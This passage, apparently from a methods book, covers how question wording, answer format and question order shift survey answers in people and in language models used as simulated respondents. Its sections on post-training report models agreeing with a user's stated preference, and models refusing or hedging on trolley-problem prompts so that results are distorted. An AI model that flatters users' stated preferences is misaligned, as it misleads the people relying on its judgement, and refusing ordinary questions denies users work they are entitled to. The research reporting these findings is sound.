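Gore led by 18 points in the ratings each man received when he came first, and by 3 points in the ratings each received when he came second. People seem to have judged the second man partly by comparison with the first and moved the two ratings closer together. The share of people who gave the two men different verdicts hardly changed, at 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other. This regularity is known as the QQ equality.

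An older experiment produced a larger shift. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37 percent said yes. Among people who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73 percent said yes. Many evidently felt they had to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with North Korea or another suitable country. The effect was significant in only 36 percent of their samples but clear when they combined all the samples, as one would expect if a modest effect exists everywhere and most of the samples are too small to detect it.

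### Lives saved, lives lost

The standard example of equivalence framing is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs.

| Description | Certain program | Gamble | Chose the certain program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% |
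| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

On average, every option saves 200 people. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to their judgment. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the gamble looks worse than the certain option. When the options are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths seem more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. The effect replicated in Klein and colleagues' combined data.

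Framing effects may not be irrational. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can carry information. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that it was probably full before. Similarly, an official who speaks of the people a program will save may seem to be recommending it. Even if such inferences are reasonable, they are a problem for an analyst, because respondents who take the wording as advice report opinions partly borrowed from the pollster.

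Political framing is usually emphasis framing, as when one news report on a planned extremist rally focuses on free speech and another on public order. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on different types of political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public starts out evenly split, an effect of that size would raise support from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

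Framing effects were small in studies where people saw competing frames, which is closer to real politics. A respondent who hears about both housing costs and neighbourhood character has to decide which matters more to them. Most surveys present only one wording, so they resemble the experiments with larger effects.

Some studies find that frames work better on people who know little about the issue, and others find the opposite. Dennis Chong and James Druckman reviewed this conflict in 2007 and traced it to two effects of knowledge. Knowledgeable people tend to hold firmer opinions, which makes them harder to move, but they also more readily see why the consideration in the frame is relevant. Knowledge weakens framing mainly when it comes with a settled view, so studies that do not measure prior opinions cannot separate the two effects.

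### From question to answer

Psychologists commonly divide answering a survey question into four stages, following work by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues in the 1980s. A respondent works out what the question means, retrieves relevant memories and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and fits that judgement to the options offered. Wording can affect each stage in a different way.

At the comprehension stage, unfamiliar and abstract terms should affect answers most, mainly among people who don't know them. A resident who has never heard of single-family zoning may think a proposal to end it is a plan to demolish houses. A short definition should shrink the effect for that resident but do little for a homeowner who already understands the rule.

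What people recall when they answer a question depends on what they associate with its words. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may refer to the same spending, but only "welfare" readily reminds people of fraud. The choice of term should have little effect on people whose memories all favor the same answer, and more on people who both pity the poor and resent waste.

At the judgement stage, a respondent needs a standard of comparison, and a previous question can provide one. Respondents rated Gore as less trustworthy when they had just been asked about Clinton, and they judged a rule about foreign reporters differently after considering reporters from their own country. These effects occur only when the earlier question is relevant to the later one, and they should be weak for people who have already made up their minds about both.

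"Forbid" and "allow" questions probably differ at the last stage, when respondents turn their attitudes into answers. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which respondents held similar attitudes under either verb but translated them differently into yes and no. "Yes, forbid" sounds drastic, so someone mildly opposed to the speeches may say no to forbidding them and also no to allowing them. People with strong views should answer consistently, and the gap should come from those in the middle. If that is right, both questions measure the same attitude about equally well but differ in where they draw the line between yes and no. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was instead that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent, which would place the effect in comprehension or retrieval.

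Answer options can also convey information. In a 1985 experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated, people used one of two scales to report how much television they watched. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option than when the scale went up to more than four and a half hours. Respondents apparently took the middle of the scale to be normal and chose their answers relative to it.

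All of this assumes that respondents make an effort. Jon Krosnick's 1991 theory of satisficing covers the cases where they do not. A satisficing respondent skips or shortens some of the stages and settles for a good enough answer, for instance by agreeing with a statement, taking the first acceptable option or saying "don't know". Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is hard, the respondent finds such thinking difficult, or motivation is low, as it may be late in a long questionnaire. Satisficing should therefore make answers depend on whether a question asks for agreement, which option comes first, and whether "don't know" is on the list. Satisficing respondents favor options near the top of a printed or on-screen list, but when an interviewer reads the list aloud, they favor the last options because those are easiest to remember.

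Education is a rough stand-in for the ability Krosnick had in mind. Schuman and Presser did not find that question design affected less educated people more, but Krosnick and Sowmya Narayan found this pattern when they reanalyzed the same experiments as a group in 1996. Silber and colleagues found that the "freedom" effect was 2.7 points smaller among highly educated people in the countries where it occurred. This difference could reflect retrieval rather than satisficing, because highly educated respondents may have thought of free speech without the prompt.

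### Answers as samples

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have no ready-made answer to most survey questions, so they average over whichever few of their considerations come to mind. These considerations are reasons and feelings for or against, and they often conflict. In this theory, which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the wording or a recent event has made accessible.

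In a simple model, a person recalls three considerations and answers with the majority. If each is favorable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a yes is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 3p² − 2p³. Now suppose a second wording doubles the odds that each recalled consideration is favorable.

| Favorable considerations under the first wording | Chance of yes, first wording | Chance of yes, second wording | Chance of the same answer if asked the first wording twice |
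| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 66% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 95% |

The same change of wording moves the torn person by 24 points and the committed person by 2. The torn person's answers also vary from day to day. So the theory predicts that wording effects will be largest on issues where people's answers are unstable over time, and among people with mixed feelings, whether or not they are well informed. It also explains how a poll of many such people can be steady. Their chance fluctuations average out, but the effect of the wording remains because everyone in that half of the sample received it.

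If acquiescence comes from satisficing, it should depend more on motivation and effort than on ambivalence, because a careless respondent can agree with a statement without having any considerations about it. A clearer questionnaire may reduce this kind of acquiescence, but it does much less for a careful respondent who is torn.

### Whether there is an opinion behind the answer

These theories bear on an old dispute about what a survey measures. In 1964 Philip Converse analyzed the answers of Americans who had been asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had switched sides, and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more disagreement. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions, and that many others had no real attitude on the issue and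 answered more or less at random.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same pattern appears if everyone has a stable opinion and the questions measure it badly. In his model, each answer is a fixed attitude plus new random error. The correlation between two interviews is then the share of the variation that comes from attitudes, and it is the same whether the interviews are two or four years apart. Once Achen corrected for the error, most of the instability disappeared, and he blamed vague questions more than a lack of opinions among citizens.

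Evidence from averaging partly supports Achen. If answers to single questions correlate at 0.4 over time and their errors are independent, the average of ten questions on the same subject should correlate at 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 0.87. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in 2008 that averages over many questions were far more stable than individual answers. But Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts this too, because a person's mix of considerations can be stable even when the few that come to mind vary. Averaging therefore shows that something lasting lies behind the answers, but not whether it is a position on the policy or a mix of considerations from which the respondent builds a position when asked.

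Questions about fictitious issues are a more direct test, because nobody can have a stored opinion on a law that does not exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975". About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the question explicitly offered a "no opinion" option. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a practitioner's guide to Schuman and Presser's book, therefore advises anyone who wants to collect informed opinion to offer a "don't know" option.

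So people can construct an answer on the spot, and the format of the question affects how many do. But two thirds of respondents declined to answer even when they were not invited to. Answers about obscure laws are also not purely random. When Schuman and Presser asked about a little-known "Monetary Control Act", respondents seemed to guess from the name that it was meant to fight inflation, and then to judge it by how much they already trusted the government in general.

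Defenders of stable attitudes can also point to comparisons between groups. Schuman and Presser proposed that wording changes the level of support but not how support correlates with other variables, which they called form-resistant correlation. Silber and colleagues found strong evidence for this. Across their countries, approval with and without "freedom" correlated at 0.90, so countries ranked in much the same order under either wording. The welfare questions are a counterexample, since in 1984 even the direction of the link with taxes depended on the label. Form resistance seems to hold when a wording shifts everyone's threshold for saying yes, and to fail when it introduces a new subject.

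The two camps are probably right about different people. Someone whose considerations nearly all favor one side gives the same answer under any reasonable wording, and it is safe to call that answer a true opinion. A torn resident may have lasting concerns, such as rents and the look of her street, without being for or against the zoning change until someone asks her about it in particular words. On many issues, most respondents may fall somewhere in between.

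### Declaring the wording set

An analyst does not have to settle this dispute in order to see that the target needs a declared wording set. If respondents build their answers, then the only facts about public support are the results under particular wordings, and any single figure has to combine them by some rule. But suppose instead that the public has a true level of support T and that each wording w shifts it by a bias b(w):

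h(w) = T + b(w)

In 1984, 64.0 percent said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, and 24.6 percent said so about welfare. T could be 64.0, with "welfare" lowering the result by 39.4 points. It could be 24.6, with "assistance to the poor" raising the result by the same amount. It could also be 44.3, with each wording off by 19.7 points in opposite directions. All three fit the data exactly, and a larger sample would not show which is right, because adding a constant to T and subtracting it from every bias leaves the results unchanged. Something from outside the data has to fix the constant. Defining the target as μ, the average over the declared set, fixes it by requiring the biases to average zero.

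The choice of wordings to include then strongly affects the answer. The 1984 survey also tried "caring for the poor", and 69.3 percent answered "too little". This wording is nearly a copy of one already in the set, yet adding it raises the average from 44.3 to 52.6 percent, which turns a minority into a majority. Weighting wordings by meaning is safer. If the two versions about the poor share half the weight and "welfare" gets the other half, the average is 45.6 percent.

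Some wordings should not be averaged together. If "welfare" brings in a second subject, as Smith thought, then an average of the two questions does not measure opinion on either subject. Smith concluded that researchers should use several measures. A politician who saw only the welfare figure might think programs for the poor could be cut without protest, while one who saw only the other figure might think those programs were popular. Here it would be better to report both figures.

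Who should choose the set of wordings depends on what the estimate is for. A referendum forecast can use the wording on the ballot. When the aim is to measure what residents value, nobody is neutral, and a city department that wants the zoning change is a poor judge of which descriptions are fair. One possible test is to allow a wording only if both supporters and opponents accept it as accurate, but no wording may pass. Supporters could object that "end single-family zoning" sounds like a ban on houses, and opponents could object that "allow small apartment buildings" hides the loss of a rule they rely on.

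A workable fallback is to let each side nominate wordings and to reject any that misstate the policy. Each side's wordings get half of the total weight however many it submits, so neither side gains by adding near-copies. Residents with no stake in the outcome could rule on disputed cases. The set and the weights have to be fixed before anyone sees results. With a silicon sample, that means before anyone runs the model on the candidate wordings, since each side could otherwise spend a few dollars to find out which nominations help it most.

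## How question wording and answer format change model answers

Once both sides have nominated their zoning questions, the analyst can run every wording on a silicon sample. The simulated results will differ between wordings. Some of that variation may match how residents react to the words, and some may come from details of the prompt that no resident would notice.

### The neutral-change test

To separate the two, researchers change a question in a way known to move people's answers, then in a way known not to, and compare the results. Replacing "allow" with "forbid" moves people, while a typing error does not. Here are invented results for three models on the zoning question:

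| Change to the question | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Allow small apartment buildings" becomes "end single-family zoning" | −4 points | −5 | −6 | 0 |
| "Apartment" becomes "apartmnet" | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |

Model A's answers change roughly as people's do. Model B's result in the top row is almost as good, but a typing error moves its answers nearly as far, so the 6-point shift may be accidental. Model C's answers are stable, but the analyst cannot use them to predict how residents would react to a different wording.

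When a change is neutral, the human result h(w) is the same for both versions, so any difference between the simulated results beyond chance is model error. An analyst can test for this error without polling anyone if earlier research has shown that people ignore such changes, but needs human results to test the model on changes that do affect people's answers.

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models in 2023, including open models from the Llama 2 series and commercial ones from OpenAI. They changed survey questions in ways tied to five known response biases in people, and in three neutral ways, such as adding typos. No model consistently responded as people do. Some answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction from people's, and some shifted significantly after a neutral change. All nine models are now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly for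 its design.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their values. They changed the question phrasing and the structure of the answer options in ten ways, and ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews. Larger models generally gave more consistent answers, but paraphrases and combinations of changes still affected every model's answers.

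Every model also favored the last option in the list. The paper's title calls such biases human-like, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also says the results mirror human response biases. The resemblance is loose here, because people favor late options mainly when they hear the list. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for cultural values in language models, notes that the difference between hearing and reading a list does not apply directly to a model processing text.

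Some researchers deal with wording effects by averaging a model's answers over several wordings. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on eight versions of each World Values Survey question. The best known of these models were from the GPT-3.5 generation. On 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half of the versions produced answers centered on the same option or on adjacent ones. The researchers judged this good enough to use the average as the model's answer. But on a scale from "strongly agree" through "agree" and "disagree" to "strongly disagree", the two middle options are adjacent, so a model could switch between agreeing and disagreeing and still meet the standard.

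*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* in effect tests how current models respond to a neutral change in wording. It compared simulated with real Europeans on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, giving the models the same survey questions with three different introductions, which began "Answer the following survey as one adult", "Take the perspective of one adult" and "Complete the following survey from the perspective of one adult". Real respondents never see such an instruction, so there is no human reaction for the model to copy. In the Swedish human data, older people scored 1.30 points lower than younger people, a gap of −1.30. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the simulated gap was −1.70, +0.90 or −0.62, depending on the introduction.

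Chance does not explain the range from −1.70 to +0.90. The researchers drew 50 answers from each group for each introduction, aiming for a standard error of at most 0.15 points for a gap averaged over the three introductions. That corresponds to about 0.26 points for a single introduction, a tenth of that range.

This study gives current models a persona, whereas most of the detailed research on them asks for the model's own judgement. A persona could weaken or strengthen the effects found in that research.

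### Preferred letters and positions

A model may favor a particular letter or position in the list, regardless of which option appears there. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested for this using questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. If a two-option question appears equally often in each order, a model that responds only to content should choose "A" half the time. All the models they tested (43, according to ELLIS's project summary, *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*) chose "A" more than half the time.

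Averaging each model's answers over every possible order of the options cancels the preference for the option labelled "A". For base models, which have only been trained to predict text, the averaged answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so most of what had looked like an opinion came from labels and order. The preference for "A" was about equally strong in models further trained as assistants, which suggests that it comes from the initial training on text.

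Researchers can test whether a model favors an option's letter or its position by reassigning the letters while keeping the options in place. *GYROval* reports that Chujie Zheng and colleagues did this in work presented in 2024 and found that the letter mattered more. Its review describes the size of option bias as well established but the direction as disputed.

Newer evidence casts doubt on the claim that these effects are large. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how user pressure changes the answers of eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models read short first-person stories and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. As a check, the researchers also varied the order and labels of the two verdicts. Swapping the letters assigned to the verdicts had no effect, and listing a verdict first in the opening question raised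 its share of answers by only 2.1 percentage points.

The main exception was gpt-5-mini. Option order shifted its answers 15.8 points towards the verdict listed first when it restated its verdict in a free reply. The shift was towards the answer listed last in the other two formats, by 23.3 points for yes/no answers and 12.9 points for lettered options. The direction of an order effect can therefore depend on the answer format, which may be one reason studies disagree about it.

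The average effect in the other models is small partly because many of the stories were easy. In 82.7 percent of the story-model pairs in the order check, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 draws, so order made no difference. If the whole effect of 2.1 points comes from the other 17.3 percent, it averages about 12 points there. Huang and Zhang also asked their yes/no and lettered questions after the model had given a first answer, which stayed in the conversation and probably made the next answer more stable. Their results are good evidence that order has little effect when a current model has a settled answer, but a survey on zoning would ask about less settled questions.

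The loneliness study also reversed its answer options, but only in a small side check with 72 draws, all for France, or six per model, age group and order. The gap between old and young moved from +1.00 to +1.33 in Mistral Small 4, from −0.17 to −0.50 in DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from +0.50 to −1.67 in GPT-5.6 Terra. If the spread of answers matches the study's planning target, the change in each gap has a standard error of up to about 1.06 points. Terra's shift of 2.17 is about twice that, which is suggestive at best in a check of three models. The study reports these figures as diagnostic only.

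### The pull of "yes" and "no"

A yes/no question mixes several influences in one answer. If a simulated resident answers no to "Do you support the zoning change?", the answer may reflect the resident's simulated opposition to the change, the model's bias towards the word "no", or its bias towards whichever option came last.

To separate these influences, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma came with opposite questions, such as whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes that action. A consistent model would say yes to "approve" as often as it says no to "oppose".

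Let d be the endorsement rate under "approve" minus the rate under "oppose" when "yes" comes first in the list of answers, and let d′ be the same difference when "no" comes first. Swapping the order reverses the influence of position but leaves the influence of the word unchanged, so

pull of the word "yes" = (d + d′) / 2

pull of the first position = (d − d′) / 2

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, d was −0.91. The model endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes". The wording of the answer accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, which implies a d′ of −0.49. The model leaned towards "no" and towards the last answer, so the two effects added together when "no" came last.

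Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the order of the labels and which one meant "yes". Huang calls any remaining tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes "verdict attachment".

| Model | Difference d | Position | Word | Verdict attachment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
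| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Reversing the question alone would make GPT-5.6-Luna look like one of the most consistent models, although it had the largest verdict attachment. In a yes/no format, a tendency to affirm and an aversion to the word "yes" could cancel each other out. Verdict attachment resembles acquiescence in people, but it is not deference to a user, because the prompts did not express anyone's opinion.

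In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun found a lean towards "no" in models that were already a generation old. Changing English questions from neutral A and B options to yes/no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. This happened whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The newer models Huang tested do not all lean the same way, so no standard correction would work for all of them. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, leaned towards the word "yes".

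These leanings matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang measured each model's stance θ on a dilemma separately, using rating scales, where −1 means complete rejection and +1 complete endorsement. The chance of an endorsement under two opposite formats is then roughly

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here m is the shift caused by the format, s measures how gradually the model moves from no to yes as its stance, θ, changes, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.3, the two formats give 66 and 34 percent at θ = 0, a difference of 32 points. At θ = 0.8, the same shift gives 97 and 88 percent. Human respondents with mixed considerations are more sensitive to wording than committed ones for much the same mathematical reason.

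A small average effect can mean that the answer format barely influences a model, or that the model's answers to most of the dilemmas were too firm for any influence to show. The format hardly changed GPT-5.4-mini's answers, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison were near its tipping point, where a bias is easiest to detect. Gemini 3 Flash was near its tipping point on only three, and the fitted curve suggests that it has sizeable biases that did not show on the other dilemmas. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning answered so decisively that the data are not enough to tell which explanation applies.

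Reasoning before answering reduces some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's d by 0.70 towards zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the effect of position from −0.13 to −0.02, but the effect of the word remained. Asking a model to reason does not guarantee that it will. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5 percent of calls.

The answer format seems to cause much of the inconsistency. When 21 model configurations gave a decision in free text, without answer options, 97.5 percent of the replies contained a clear commitment. The stances in those replies had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

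### Associations carried by words

A model learns from training text which words tend to occur together, so a word in the question or persona can bring ideas into the answer that the researcher did not intend. This is the most natural explanation for why paraphrasing a question can change the answer, but it is hard to test because few researchers can trace an answer back to the training text that influenced it.

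The loneliness study offers some indirect evidence. A common stereotype links loneliness with old age, but in all four countries surveyed, younger adults reported more of it. The figures for Italy, on the scale from 3 to 9, show what happened when GPT-5.6 Terra answered as a person of a given age and when it estimated the distribution of scores in that age group:

| Italy | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 65 or older |
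| --- | --- | --- |
| Human survey | 5.09 | 4.19 |
| Terra answering as one person | 5.33 | 5.98 |
| Terra estimating the group's scores | 4.95 | 4.10 |

Terra could evidently produce roughly accurate figures for older Italians, but it portrayed them as much lonelier when the prompt said "You are aged 65 or older". In three countries, Mistral Small 4 similarly did markedly worse when the persona mentioned age than when it did not. Both results make sense if the phrase "65 or older" activates the stereotype that older people are lonely.

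Other explanations are possible, since the estimation task also used a different answer format and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept the ages in the right order in every country. The study suggests varying the words for age while keeping the model the same. If "aged 72", "retired" and "born in 1950" produced very different levels of loneliness, that would be more direct evidence for word associations.

In the zoning survey, the phrase "older homeowner" may likewise trigger a stereotype that older homeowners oppose new buildings, and "neighborhood character" in the question may strengthen that effect. The more accurate the stereotype is, the more closely the resulting shift in the model's answers will resemble the shift among real older homeowners.

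### Agreement learned in post-training

After learning to predict text, most models go through post-training, in which developers use example answers and ratings to turn them into assistants. People often rate agreeable answers highly, so this stage could teach a model to agree with the user. If it does, leading questions should have a large effect on the model's answers.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this on 106 models with one of the mildest ways to lead a respondent, a tag at the end of a sentence. The 20 test cases were personal decisions between two defensible options, such as cat names or job offers. Parikh tested both options in every case, so a model's own preference between them cancels out. The model could reply only yes or no. The table gives the average share of yes answers:

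| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The tagged versions turn the question into a statement, such as "Willow is the better choice, right?" With the wording in the top row, 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?" Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a model can accept that either option might be better. The "go with" wording is less open to that reading, and its gap was smaller but still averaged about 21 points.

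Older models tended to agree slightly more when "right?" was added, while newer ones agree less. Research on conversation would predict more agreement, because such a tag puts pressure on a listener to confirm. With the wording in the top row, the effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1-Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the six model families Parikh followed, all but DeepSeek show this reversal.

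The newer models' reaction to the tag "right?" seems to depend on the grammatical form of the request. They have not simply learned to discount leading questions, because agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models, when the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" That statement reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as the tag does. The reaction is also not tied to one particular word, since replacing "right?" with "correct?" produced nearly the same pattern across models.

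The measured effect of a leading question also depends on the neutral question it is compared with. Across the panel, "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 or 17.0 points, depending on which neutral wording in the table was the baseline. Within a model, when a neutral wording drew 10 points more agreement, the corresponding question with "right?" drew only about 6 points more, so the measured effect of the tag was about 4 points more negative. Anyone who reports the effect of a leading question therefore has to state which neutral question was used for comparison.

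The best evidence that post-training causes the "maybe?" gap comes from four open models whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. None of the base versions agreed detectably more with "maybe?" than with "right?". After post-training, all four did:

| Model | Gap after post-training |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | +10 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +13 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | +22 points |
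| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +28 points |

Post-training also increased agreement with a user who had stated a preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, that effect grew from 19 to 42 points during the stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The latest commercial models resist the cue "right?", but none of these four models did, so the resistance probably comes from a training step that the open recipes lack. Parikh could not identify the step.

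Post-training does not increase every kind of agreement. Parikh notes that Tjuatja and colleagues found models trained on human feedback to be less sensitive than base models when survey items asked for agreement. A model can agree with a user's stated preference without agreeing with any statement a questionnaire presents, so analysts should test the two separately. Parikh did not ask any model to answer as someone else, and "shouldn't it?" could affect a simulated resident differently.

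### Words that trigger refusals

Some wordings change the result because the model stops answering. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) replicated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that asked models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The original experiment used a single prompt, which named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?"

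With that prompt, GPT-4o said yes 14 percent of the time. When asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it said yes 99 percent of the time. The first figure was low mostly because 69 percent of the replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. Only about 17 percent were "no", so the low figure did not reflect a conviction that pulling the lever is wrong. An analyst who dropped the refusals and unclear replies would report 45 percent support instead of 14 percent.

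Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the advisory wording "Should I". That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o said yes every time in another version that replaced only the opening mention of the trolley problem with a full description. The refusals seem to have required both a request for advice and a scenario that the prompt named but did not describe. "Should I" and "Is it morally permissible" also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. That difference may partly explain GPT-4o-mini's answers to the footbridge problem, where saving five people requires pushing one to his death. It endorsed the push 7 percent of the time under the first wording and 92 percent under the second.

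Even the order of the answer options affected refusals. On the footbridge problem, changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" lowered the refusal rate of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, from 55 to 28 percent. Its share of "no" answers rose from 40 to 66 percent. A researcher who looked only at the "no" answers would see a change of moral opinion, but most of the increase came from replies that had been refusals.

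These are older models, and refusal seems rare in recent tests on less sensitive matters. The loneliness study, for example, recorded none. But hedging may be more common than it looks, because a forced yes/no format can hide it. When Parikh's prompts named both options, models more often said no to each, which looks like a way of declining to choose. A simulated resident who says no to both "Is the zoning change better?" and "Is the current rule better?" may also be declining to choose, but a survey that asked only one of these questions would count the answer as opposition.

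Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30 percent of the time on March 5, 2026, but only 14 percent of the time nine days later, although the prompt, the settings and the model's version number were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model. An analyst who tests one wording this week and another next week could mistake such a change for a wording effect, so it is safer to alternate the wordings within the same session.

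## How earlier questions and surrounding text change model answers

A city's survey would probably ask about other topics besides zoning. If it asks about rising rents first, some residents will still be thinking about rents when they reach the zoning question. An earlier question can also affect simulated respondents, but the analyst can remove that effect.

### Why order works differently in a model

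Familiarity with the questions seems to weaken order effects in people. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) cites two field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 US presidential campaigns, in which order effects on issue opinions shrank as the election approached.

Earlier questions and answers affect a language model's next answer only because they are part of the text from which it computes that answer. If the analyst asks each question in a fresh session containing only the persona prompt and that question, no other question can affect the answer. But this also removes any question-order effect that real residents would show. If asking about rents first raised real support for the zoning change by 4 points, fresh sessions would not reproduce that rise. Fresh sessions therefore suit an analyst who wants opinion on zoning without a particular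 context, but not one forecasting the result of a particular questionnaire.

Keeping the questions together does not guarantee a human-like order effect either. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how a model's own earlier answer affects its next one in 22 open models. Each conversation asked two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in the odds of a yes to the second question.

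In the three base models, a yes to one question usually made a yes to a second more likely. But in 15 of the 19 post-trained models, a first yes made a second yes less likely for more than half of the question pairs. In one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direction depended on the model's role. The second answer moved in the same direction as the first in 12 percent of pairs when the instructions told the model to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey, and in 81 percent when they described a helpful assistant. An order effect measured on a model acting as an assistant may therefore reverse when the model simulates a survey respondent.

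Armstrong also looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes for each token. Whatever the topic, the activations after a yes answer differed from those after a no answer largely along one direction. Removing that component left at most 17 percent of the effect. So the earlier answer changes the activations in a similar way each time, but whether this makes the next answer more likely to be yes or no depends on the second question, the model's training and its instructions. Armstrong inserted the first answers, and the effect may differ when a model generates them itself.

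### The QQ equality

Researchers have one way to check whether a model's order effects resemble human ones without running a new poll. The QQ equality, which held in the Clinton–Gore experiment, states that the probability of two yes/no answers disagreeing is the same in both question orders. For questions A and B, define

q = [P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes)] − [P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)]

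The equality holds when q = 0. Here is an invented example in which random halves of a sample hear the rent and zoning questions in different orders:

| Answers | Rents first | Zoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 48% | 40% |
| Yes on rents, no on zoning | 22% | 20% |
| No on rents, yes on zoning | 8% | 10% |
| No to both | 22% | 30% |
| All yes answers on rents | 70% | 60% |
| All yes answers on zoning | 56% | 50% |

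Question order changes support on both questions, but in each column 30 percent of people give different answers to the two questions, so q is zero. Probability theory alone does not require q to be zero.

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as an axis. Giving an answer turns the arrow onto that answer's axis, and the arrow's new position determines the probabilities of the answers to the next question. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on two laboratory experiments and 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each. It held closely across these 72 datasets.

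The quantum model is not the only possible explanation. Kang shows that a simple habit of repetition also produces the equality. Suppose a person repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question independently. If a and b are the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first, the probability of disagreement is

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

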